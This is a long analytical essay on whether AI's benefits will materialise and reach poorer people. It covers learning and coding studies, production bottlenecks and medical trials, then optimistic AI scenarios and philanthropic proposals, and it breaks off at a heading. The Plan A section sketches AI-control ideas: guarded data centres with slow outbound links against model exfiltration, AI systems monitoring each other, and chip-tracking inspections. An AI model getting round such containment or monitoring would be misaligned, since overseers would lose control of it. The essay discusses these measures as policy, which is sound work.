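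Pupils who use AI eagerly may be using it to avoid work. A study of about 26,000 pupils in one Chinese county compared those who had started using AI on their own with those who had not. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* reports that the AI users' homework scores rose by 18% and their homework time fell by 30%, but their monthly exam results fell by 20%. The Decoder's *A 26000 student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* adds that the full loss in entrance exams, 18 to 24%, took about two years to appear, far longer than most trials last. But the study was not a randomised trial. It relied on pupils' own reports of when they began using AI, and some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school.

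Trials suggest that AI's effect on learning depends heavily on how pupils use it. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkey, in which free use of a chatbot left pupils worse at maths. De Simone and colleagues note that the results were better when the chatbot's instructions protected learning. Unrestricted AI isn't always harmful, though. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they then took without it, and were still ahead a week later. Supervised undergraduates may benefit more from AI than younger pupils doing homework alone.

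### More code, few more releases

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost any other profession, and they leave detailed records of what they produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

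| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Customers seem to have gained even less. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any. A growing share of the new apps had hardly any users.

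This was not a randomised trial either. Someone may adopt an AI tool because they are about to start a big project, and would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters were already speeding up, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. They could not measure quality directly, and they left out the software that companies write for their own use. App store data would not show, for example, the benefit to a bank that uses AI to repair its payment system.

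Company accounts might show such gains, but so far most companies do not report them. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). Eighty per cent said that AI had made them more productive, but 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share has not risen from the 39% reported in McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* (2025), even though more organisations now use AI widely.

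People are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial that Demirer and colleagues cite, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%, although the programmers believed they had worked faster. Those tools are now out of date, but their mistake is still a reason to doubt the 80%. The 37% has a different weakness, because profit doesn't always reflect benefits to customers. If AI cuts every insurer's costs by 5% and competition makes them cut premiums to match, their profits stay the same while their customers are better off.

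### Where the gains get stuck

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks. Before a company releases software, somebody has to decide what it should do, review the code, test it and take responsibility for it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The estimate is close to the 0.2 that Allen found for capital and labour in Britain in 1810.

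A simplified version of their model has only two inputs, code *c* and human review *h*, each measured relative to its level before AI. If both matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = [(*c*⁻³ + *h*⁻³)/2]^(−1/3).

With 2.8 times as much code and the same amount of review, output rises by 24%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If review capacity also doubles, output reaches almost 2.3 times its earlier level. On these assumptions, a company whose reviewers are already busy would gain very little from a better code generator and far more from a tool that doubles how much they can check.

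In medicine, clinical trials are a similar bottleneck, and regulators require them for good reasons. Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the more advanced drugs that AI has helped to design. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in 2025, the 18 on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. Groups this small can't establish how well a drug works or reveal its rarer side effects, so rentosertib needs larger and longer trials.

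Suppose a drug takes three years to design and eight to test. If AI cut the design time to nothing, patients would still wait eight years. Faster design alone therefore can't deliver the decades of medical progress in a few years that Amodei has predicted. But AI could also make testing more productive by choosing better drugs to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines.

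Companies also have to reorganise their work, as American factories did before electric motors made them much more productive. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 6% of respondents credit AI with a significant benefit and at least 5% of operating profit. Nearly three-quarters of this group say their organisations have fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the rest. This is only a correlation, and well-run firms may simply be better at both reorganising and making money. McKinsey also sells advice on that kind of redesign. About one respondent in five said running costs had led their organisation to limit its use of AI.

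Low demand seems to be the bottleneck that better technology is least able to remove. People have limited time for new apps, and many pupils don't want an AI tutor, even a patient one. Someone who can't afford a diabetes test still can't buy one when software recommends it.

### Who has access

Estimates of AI use by country are rough, and they differ on whether the gap between countries is closing. Microsoft estimated from data on its own products that about 25% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 14% in the rest of the world. That gap had widened slightly since the first half of the year. Among programmers, the gap between countries seems to be narrowing. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more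 than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions (short blocks of code) in the United States, and that the US lead over other countries is shrinking. But they compared only six major countries, and programmers anywhere are likely to have a computer and a good internet connection.

Counting users can also hide differences in how much people benefit. In the Nigerian trial, pupils from better-off families gained more from the same sessions, perhaps because some of the poorer ones had hardly used a computer before. The trial took place only in schools with computer labs, so it left out many of the poorest pupils, and even these schools had power cuts and internet outages. In the American reading trials, the children who used the AI tutor tended to be the stronger pupils. Among respondents at companies with revenues above $1 billion, 40%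 reported using AI agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22%.

Little of this is due to the price of the AI itself. Copilot was free to the Nigerian schools, and Penda paid four cents a patient. Poor clinics and schools usually lack the electronic records, computers, reliable electricity and trained staff that make the AI useful. A donor who wants poor people to share in AI's benefits may do more good by paying for these than by subsidising access to a chatbot.

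### Whether better AI would close the gap

All of these studies measured systems that are already out of date or soon will be. Penda's trial used GPT-4o in mid-2025, and the Nigerian pupils used a version of GPT-4. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but most of AI Consult's warnings were already sound, and officers often ignored them. Officers might trust an assistant that was more accurate or explained itself better, but this trial doesn't show how much difference that would make.

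The gap between the growth in code and the growth in software releases may not last. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%, though the amount of code grew much more. If AI can eventually review and test code as reliably as people do, the human bottleneck could largely disappear. In the simplified model, this would mean increasing *h* along with *c*. The same could happen in other office work, but drug trials will still take time to show whether patients stay well, and people will still decide whether they want what AI offers.

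Companies have strong reasons to remove bottlenecks that cost them money, such as a backlog of unreviewed code, so effective altruists are probably right to leave that work to the market. None of these studies compares what donors achieve with what companies achieve, so they can't show that philanthropy would close the other gaps faster. A donor could easily waste money by giving every school an AI tutor that few pupils use.

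Donors seem more likely to help where nobody can profit from finding out what works. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial, partly because of the cost. If half of 100,000 patients had the assistant, the model fees would be about $2,000, and nearly all the expense would come from following up the patients. A company that sells such an assistant has little reason to pay for that, since a good result would also help its rivals and a bad one could ruin its product. But health ministries across Africa would learn from a larger trial whether the assistant was worth buying.

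## Written scenarios of a transition that goes well

Nobody can run a trial on a society that has superintelligent AI, so people who want to know how its arrival could go well have to imagine it, and some have done so in detail. Writing a scenario requires the author to say what happens, in what order, and who does it. For example, a bare prediction that AI will cure cancer can leave out who pays for the treatment, but that omission would be obvious in a year-by-year account of the next decade.

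A coherent story may still be very unlikely. If a path has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Extra detail can't raise that chance, though it often makes a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, although the longer story can't be more probable than one part of it.

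How much a scenario's low probability matters depends on its purpose. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to predict what would happen, so a low probability counts against it. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* contains five contrasting futures that leave out British government action so that officials can test policies against each one. A scenario can also recommend a course of action. An unlikely course may still be worth following if the alternatives are worse, but the author then has to show that people could carry it out.

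### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known optimistic scenario is *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Amodei, the head of an AI company. It describes the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. He predicts that millions of copies, running at 10 to 100 times human speed, would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in those five to ten years.

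Amodei doesn't expect such a system to transform the world overnight, because progress requires more than intelligence. A brilliant biologist still has to wait for cells to grow, and a brilliant physicist can't choose between theories without data from a particle accelerator. Some processes are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and habits also slow progress, and an AI system that respects people can't simply override them. Amodei thinks AI will find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by developing cell models that replace some animal experiments.

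Amodei bases his case for a tenfold acceleration on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that he thinks drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A few researchers make them, often several each, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or money. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He infers that far more talent would produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

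Even if Amodei is right about the discoveries, the overall speedup also depends on the rest of biology. Suppose discoveries account for half of all progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half continues at its old pace. Progress is then 5.5 times as fast, so ten years bring 55 years' worth. Progress is much slower if every advance requires a discovery and then a long period of testing. If each stage takes up half the time and only discovery speeds up tenfold, a century of work takes 5 + 50 = 55 years. Amodei avoids this conclusion by arguing that testing would speed up too.

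Amodei says clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The statistics support this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. By the usual standards, a trial needs about 400 patients in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but only 16 to detect an effect of 1. Safety is harder to establish quickly. Researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. No one can learn within a year whether a drug postpones old age by decades, although Amodei hopes that reliable biological signs of ageing would let researchers tell sooner.

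He notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year, and concludes that human scientists alone would eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, death rates would fall by 87% in 100 years. The 95% reduction he considers possible would take almost 150 years, so a compressed century would fall short of it unless progress also beat the trend.

The extrapolation is weaker for lifespan. Amodei suggests that people might live to 150, since life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century and might double again. But he acknowledges that most of that gain came from fewer children dying. In the United States, a 65-year-old could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900 and about 18 more in 2000. Another century of similar gains would add six to nine years to life expectancy at 65. Lifespans of 150 would require treatments that slow ageing. His best evidence that such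 treatments are possible is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%.

Most of the essay's forecasts can't yet be proved wrong, because their timelines start only once powerful AI exists. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. AI systems have since begun to prove new mathematical theorems, which is one of the abilities in his definition. But METR found in the autumn of 2026 that people still directed the research at Anthropic, his company, so the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" does not seem to exist there yet.

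One of Amodei's premises is that medicines, unlike nuclear power, generally reach patients once they have been developed. This is much truer in rich countries than in poorer ones. In the Nairobi trial of AI Consult, fewer than a quarter of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure began treatment, although cheap drugs for it have existed for decades.

### Where Amodei is less confident

Amodei says he is less sure that AI will reduce poverty than that it will produce new medicines, because economic development depends much more on institutions and on what people are willing to do. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Even with generous donors, HIV treatment took 16 years to reach ten million people in poor and middle-income countries. Amodei hopes new technology will make delivery easier. A single-dose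 malaria vaccine would be simpler to provide than repeated treatment, and altered mosquitoes that can't carry a disease might protect people without anyone having to reach each patient.

He points to polio as a disease that campaigns have nearly eradicated, but polio also shows how hard the last step can be. Recorded cases of wild polio rose from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where violence and distrust keep vaccinators away from many children. AI might plan better routes for vaccinators, but it can't make those routes safe.

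His economic goal for the developing world is growth of 20% a year, half from better decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He calls this a dream scenario and says it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Even ten years looks optimistic. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $13,000 in China. At 20% a year, the African figure would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. If the population also grows by 2.5% a year, catching up takes about 12 years. That would still be faster growth than any large region has ever had.

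Amodei is least confident about peace and democracy. He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will favour them, since it can help a dictator with propaganda and surveillance as easily as it helps anyone else. He proposes what he calls an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until its rivals found it better to accept the same terms. Poor countries would then receive medicine and wealth partly as a reward for political loyalty. The strategy also requires the democracies to develop AI quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the slowdown Amodei called for two years later.

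He expects people's work to remain valuable while AI can do only part of each job, but not in the long run. He suggests a universal basic income might be a small part of the solution, and admits he has no clear answer.

In the essay, Amodei explains that he and Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits partly because market forces make many of them seem inevitable, whereas people can still change the risks. This is the argument from neglectedness, and it would support effective altruists in leaving the benefits to the market. But he is least confident about poor countries and democratic government, where he also asks for the most deliberate effort. His forecasts suggest that the argument works well for new medicines in rich countries but badly for most of his other hopes.

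A commenter on the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* pointed out that Amodei's essay has AI reach the level of the best human experts and then stay near it for five to ten years, even though AI systems that good could presumably build much better ones. If Amodei expected someone to hold AI at that level on purpose, the commenter wrote, he should say so. Amodei says in a footnote that AI systems probably will build better ones, but that experiments and institutions would still limit the effect. That may be a fair answer about the speed of medical progress, but it doesn't explain how people would stay in control of systems far more intelligent than themselves.

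### A slowdown until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. It describes "Plan A", their recommendation for how the world should handle superintelligence. They expect companies to build superintelligence in about 2030 if nobody intervenes, but in the scenario governments delay it until 2040. During the delay, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario simply assumes that the government follows his team's advice.

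Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the text of Plan A, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan begins with an agreement between the United States and China. Neither trusts the other, so each has to be able to catch the other cheating. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory to licensed data centres. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and many of the rest can be traced through sales records. Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of them. Inspectors from each country would then monitor activity in the other's data centres, using equipment that needs another year or two of development.

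If the agreement collapsed, the United States and China would have far more computing power than when they signed it, and the race could restart at a more dangerous point. The plan therefore makes the new data centres easy to disable or destroy. According to the forum summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side might hold switches that disable the other's chips. Or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed and with less danger of starting a world war.

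In Plan A, the two governments set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together during the early 2030s. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people. Companies and researchers then use enormous numbers of these systems to cure diseases, run much of the economy and work on alignment. The systems stay in guarded data centres, whose connections to the outside are so slow that copying a system out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Amodei's scenario depends on AI staying at about this level for several years, and Plan A's ceiling would explain why it does.

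The Japanese trade press article *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* (ITmedia) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models while people go on using existing ones. Most other countries have joined by 2030. By 2035, AI and robots do about 85% of the work and the economy grows by about 100% a year. The American government taxes or otherwise collects income from AI and robots and pays every citizen a dividend.

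Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, while ITmedia gives a figure on the order of $1 million for 2035. For 340 million Americans, $25,000 each comes to $8.5 trillion, or about 28% of the country's present output. At $1.6 million each, the total is $544 trillion, about 18 times present output. Even if the government took all national income, it could pay this only if the economy had doubled more than four times by 2035. ITmedia's figure would require the economy to grow about elevenfold. Alexander says all the amounts allow for extreme deflation, so they may be a better measure of how cheap goods become than of how rich people feel, since a household that could buy a thousand of today's cars might still be unable to afford a house by the sea.

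In a passage of the scenario that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's launch post, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. Such growth is also dangerous, because differences in growth rates would quickly change countries' relative size. Alexander notes that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. Under the plan, countries therefore restrict the fastest growth to special zones that all of them can monitor.

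In the scenario, governments give AI control over a few extreme powers around 2040, once researchers are very confident that it is aligned. Elected and other leaders still make policy, but an AI system controls the nuclear weapons and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Alexander explains that by then badly behaved people would be a greater danger than AI. The authors moved their plans for dividing up the galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement because they feared that policymakers would find the plans strange. Rudolf and Florence had blamed the same fear for the shortage of positive visions.

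### Whether going slower would bring more

Alexander claims that Plan A's slow world would develop faster than the one its opponents hope for. He says it would bring growth above 100% a year in the 2030s, when the economist Tyler Cowen might want more than 10%, and a cure for cancer by 2035, when the investor Marc Andreessen might want one by 2050. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his team are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people will enjoy the abundance only if they avoid the risks.

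Alexander is comparing his own forecast of what AI can do with a much more modest forecast by people who want to go fast. Slowing down would not be better in every case, since an aligned superintelligence in 2030 would presumably produce more growth than a pause at human level. But he favors a slowdown because, on his view of the technology, a rush would probably end in disaster and a slower path would bring almost the same benefits.

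How much the delay must reduce the risk depends on how dangerous a rush would be. At current death rates, almost 8% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. Suppose, to favor the case for rushing, that a successful launch in 2030 would save all of them and that Plan A would save none before 2040. ITmedia reports that the plan's authors put the probability that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 30%. If a rush carries a 30% risk, the plan saves lives as long as it reduces the risk below 24%. If a rush carries a 10% risk, the plan has to reduce it to about 2.5%. Medical progress under the ceiling would make both requirements easier to meet, and the calculation leaves out any benefit from preventing a permanent dictatorship.

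Alexander concedes that if AI is going to produce only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything, but says the plan would then make little difference. A commenter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that people would wait longer for those inventions and gain nothing in return. A ceiling on AI at the level of human geniuses would have no effect if AI never reached that level. But the 2029 pause on new models would take effect immediately and delay ordinary improvements in medicine and software, whether or not superintelligence was close.

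### Whether the agreement would last

Plan A also limits how long the delay can last. Arms control agreements tend to break down, and the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might also build a dangerous system in secret, though Plan A estimates that this would take more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a small laboratory do the same. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible during the delay. Alexander concludes that people have decades to finish the work and can't count on centuries.

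Some critics think algorithms are the plan's weakest point. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter predicted that researchers would find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Because the plan makes all research public, everyone would have the method, including anybody with hidden chips. He wanted governments to forbid researchers from sharing such discoveries. One of the plan's authors replied that it already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, either could use it secretly and the other couldn't rule that out.

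Participants in that discussion also disagree about the recommendation. A commenter who had worked on the project for months would prefer tight limits on the supply of chips, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years. Others want a delay of more than 25 years, possibly to let people enhance human intelligence first. The scenario includes a longer pause, called Plan S, which the author who replied to the critics said might even be better than Plan A.

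China might have bad reasons to sign. The authors give a covert project less than a 10% chance of winning and conclude that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that China could gain from an agreement that slowed America even if its own secret project failed. This is a real motive, and Alexander relies on something like it when he argues that a country that is behind should welcome an enforced tie. But it gives American politicians a reason to refuse, and to sign they would have to believe that racing was more dangerous than giving up their lead.

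Domestic politics raises the same difficulty. A reader of the launch post thought the scenario assumed that political leaders would accept the AI safety movement's view of the world by 2028. He argued that a government that did accept it might simply take over the AI companies, which voters already dislike. A contributor to the effective altruists' *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspected that much of the scenario was too strange to persuade policymakers. Alexander says the political will comes from trustworthy AI forecasters, which will convince voters and politicians which policies work. That could help in the 2030s, but it can't explain the original agreement, which has to come before those forecasters exist.

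The authors have an unusually good record as forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, came second out of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to predict AI progress. This is a reason to take seriously what they expect if nobody acts. It tells us less about a world in which America makes only good decisions, because no forecaster has been tested on such a world. The least certain step is probably the work on alignment. Researchers would have to use AI systems they don't fully trust to find out how to build ones they can trust. The scenario gives them several years and billions of AI assistants, but it can't show that this would be enough.

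### Aiming for a place to stop and think

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a viatopia, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future is. Unlike Plan A, the proposal doesn't specify countries, dates or payments. MacAskill compares people today to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can see the sense in climbing to higher ground. One version of a viatopia is the "long reflection", an earlier idea of his and Ord's, in which humanity makes itself safe and then takes its time to work out what a good future would be.

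He rejects utopianism, which he defines as choosing an ideal society and aiming for it, because people have chosen so badly. Most utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards now look repellent, and the people who wrote them were as sure of themselves as we are. He expects our descendants to think as badly of our utopias. He and Moorhouse likewise found many hidden flaws in seemingly happy societies.

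MacAskill also rejects what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, solving the most urgent problems one by one without a larger plan. He thinks that superintelligence will bring too many huge problems at once, so people will need a way to rank them, and that a society that deals only with urgent problems may take short-term gains at the expense of its future. Popper had a strong reason to prefer small steps, since people can notice and correct small mistakes. But that takes time, which an intelligence explosion might not allow. Anyone who shares Popper's outlook therefore has a reason to support a slowdown like Plan A's, which would let people keep learning from mistakes.

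MacAskill suggests two groups of features, in a list he calls provisional. The first group would help a society whatever it wanted, much as health and money help a person whatever her plans. It consists of material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. The second group would help a society choose well. Such a society would keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, make decisions in ways that give people as much as possible of what they value, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

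A critic can fairly object that such a list is too vague to guide anyone. MacAskill asks whether we should speed AI up to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. His list includes both abundance and low risk, so it supports both answers without showing how to weigh them. Its features can also conflict. A society that protects its institutions from being overturned closes off some futures, and if those institutions turn out to be bad, their stability is a defect. It is also hard to measure whether better arguments are winning.

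The list is more useful for criticising other people's plans. Amodei hopes the democracies' advantage might lead to an "eternal 1991", with liberal democracy permanently on top. This does well on stability and perhaps on avoiding war, but someone who takes the list seriously would ask how a victorious coalition could correct its own mistakes once no rival could resist it. Plan A does better at keeping futures open, since it spreads AI among many companies and countries. Its auction of galaxies looks more doubtful, because it could settle one of the largest questions soon after superintelligence arrives. Someone who thought only about preventing extinction might not raise these objections.

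The list also leaves out how people will share the abundance. A society in which one family owned nearly everything could score well on wealth, knowledge, trade and safety. It would be less likely to have the listed features that concern collective decisions, but MacAskill does not say how much each person should have or who should provide it.

### Who decides, who gains, and what has to come first

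| | Who decides | How benefits reach people | Role of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A coalition of democracies, working with AI companies | Markets, health campaigns and aid, with access partly in return for political support | He assumes that people have dealt with the main risks |
| AI Futures Project | The United States and China, with AI guarding the most dangerous powers from about 2040 | A yearly dividend, and a share of the wealth for other countries | It comes first, and the benefits arrive while people work on it |
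| Forethought | Not specified, beyond fair and reflective decision-making | Not specified | One of about ten conditions |

People in poor countries have little say in either of the detailed scenarios. In Plan A, other governments can observe and follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and some of the wealth. Alexander remarks that the agreement doesn't strictly need them and calls their inclusion "a nice gesture". Their inclusion would therefore be easy to withdraw once the crisis has passed. In Amodei's scenario, poor countries have slightly more bargaining power because the coalition wants their support, but the coalition would lose that reason to be generous if it won. Neither scenario gives them anything as secure as the dividend Americans receive.

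These writers all think a good future requires avoiding catastrophe, but they disagree about how much more it requires. Amodei first says that the risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future, but later writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely" and will take great sacrifice. These claims are consistent if a world of AI-powered dictatorships is itself one of the risks, but then reducing risk includes much political work that few safety researchers do. Alexander expects genius-level AI to solve most problems once people control it safely, so for him safety is nearly the whole task. MacAskill expects even a safe and rich society to go wrong unless it is also good at deciding what it wants.

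The physicist Michael Nielsen, who discusses how to be optimistic about dangerous technology in *Which Future?*, has argued in other essays that alignment would not make AI safe. Anyone who understands nature deeply enough to cure every disease also understands how to create new ones, so even an obedient AI system that speeds up science will speed up the discovery of cheap ways to kill on a huge scale. He adds that alignment research hastens the development of AI products by making them more attractive to customers. Nielsen is still an optimist of a kind. He wants societies to get better at supplying safety as their technology becomes more powerful, and he observes that markets already supply it well when accidents would directly harm customers, such as airline passengers, but do much worse when the harm falls on other people.

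If Nielsen is right, nobody can make the world safe first and pursue the benefits later, because each new benefit may bring a new danger. Plan A allows for this by restricting the fastest growth to monitored zones. Amodei's scenario is more exposed, since people would have ten years to prepare for the next century's advances in biology. His hopes for medicine depend on defences against engineered disease improving about as fast as the cures.

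## Proposals for securing and sharing the benefits

If each new benefit may bring a new danger, donors have to weigh a proposal's effect on catastrophic risk as well as the good it does. In 2026, companies, donors and governments began to act on several proposals, mostly for medical research and for giving the public a stake in AI companies. Proposals for better decisions and for the long run are at a much earlier stage.

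### Removing bottlenecks in science and medicine

*The Launch Sequence* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, is a collection of plans for what IFP thinks America needs to build for advanced AI and nobody would otherwise build fast enough. Ten of the plans are for speeding up science and seven are for strengthening security. In one, robots would make and test new AI-designed materials. Another would create a database of a million peptides (short chains of amino acids) to help AI find new antibiotics. Companies have little reason to develop new antibiotics because doctors keep them in reserve.

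In January 2026, IFP called for more ideas. Applicants send a pitch of 200 to 400 words, which must explain why market forces won't solve the problem soon enough. IFP is in effect looking for cases where altruists can't leave AI's benefits to companies. If a pitch succeeds, IFP's staff spend 8 to 14 weeks helping the author turn it into a full plan. IFP also pays the author $10,000 and introduces them to donors.

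IFP particularly wants to shorten the wait between a drug's discovery and its arrival in clinics. Regulators could approve a method of delivering gene therapies once, so that new therapies using it wouldn't each need a complete review. They could also accept more surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. These have a mixed record. Regulators were able to approve HIV drugs sooner by looking at the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of waiting for data on deaths. But in 2021 the American regulator approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared protein deposits from the brain. Its trials had not clearly shown that it helped patients, and the manufacturer abandoned it in 2024.

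IFP says one of its plans, for a new way of funding large scientific teams, inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation. If that is right, a short policy paper led to more funding than most foundations give in a year. But IFP is judging its own influence, and it will take years to find out whether the programme produces better science.

Most drugs fail in human trials, and the companies' files on them, which include animal tests, manufacturing details and letters to the regulator, usually stay secret. Another plan, now the subject of a small experiment, is to buy these files and publish them. Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* reports that CTD Commons, a project of the charity 1Day Sooner that is pursuing the plan, has a $500,000 grant and three sets of files, that copies should cost a few tens of thousands of dollars each,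 and that two attempts to buy more failed this year. At $30,000 each, the grant would pay for about 16 sets. That may be enough to learn whether companies will sell, but probably not to train an AI system to explain why drugs fail.

The grant is part of an OpenAI Foundation programme of more than $125 million, described in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). The programme also pays for data on how drug molecules spread through the body and how patients' immune systems respond to tumours. The paper's best precedent is AlphaFold, an AI system that learned to predict protein shapes from a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. No company would have built that archive alone. Protein shapes were an unusually suitable problem, though, because scientists could check each prediction against the real shape. It is much harder to check whether a cancer vaccine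 will help a particular patient.

Biohub, a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, has a larger plan to measure how cells respond to a vast range of changes. According to CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, the $1.8 billion includes more than $500 million of earlier federal spending, so the new money is closer to $1.3 billion. Companies that contribute can use the data before the public can. That delay seems reasonable, since researchers might otherwise not have the data at all.

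The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* gives no date for spending it. Entrevue puts the foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $250 billion, so the $1 billion the foundation plans to give away this year is about 0.4% of its wealth. An ordinary American foundation has to pay out 5% a year, which would be about $12.5 billion here. However, a foundation that began making grants only this year would struggle to spend that much well. Jacob Trefethen runs the foundation's health programme, one of the largest new efforts on AI's benefits. He previously oversaw more than $500 million of grants at Coefficient Giving, the effective altruists' main funder.

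The OpenAI Foundation's largest grant so far, $100 million, is for delivering an existing cure for hepatitis C. Pills cure more than 95% of patients within 8 to 12 weeks, according to pharmaphorum's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $100m to boost hepatitis C cure rates*, but most Americans with the infection remain uncured. The foundation's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* sets a goal of doubling the cure rate by giving AI to health departments and clinics. The goal is good, but AI prompts did not get more patients into treatment in the Nairobi trial. Egypt's government did not need AI to screen about 60 million people for the virus and treat more than four million, mostly with cheap local copies of the drugs.

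### Sharing the gains

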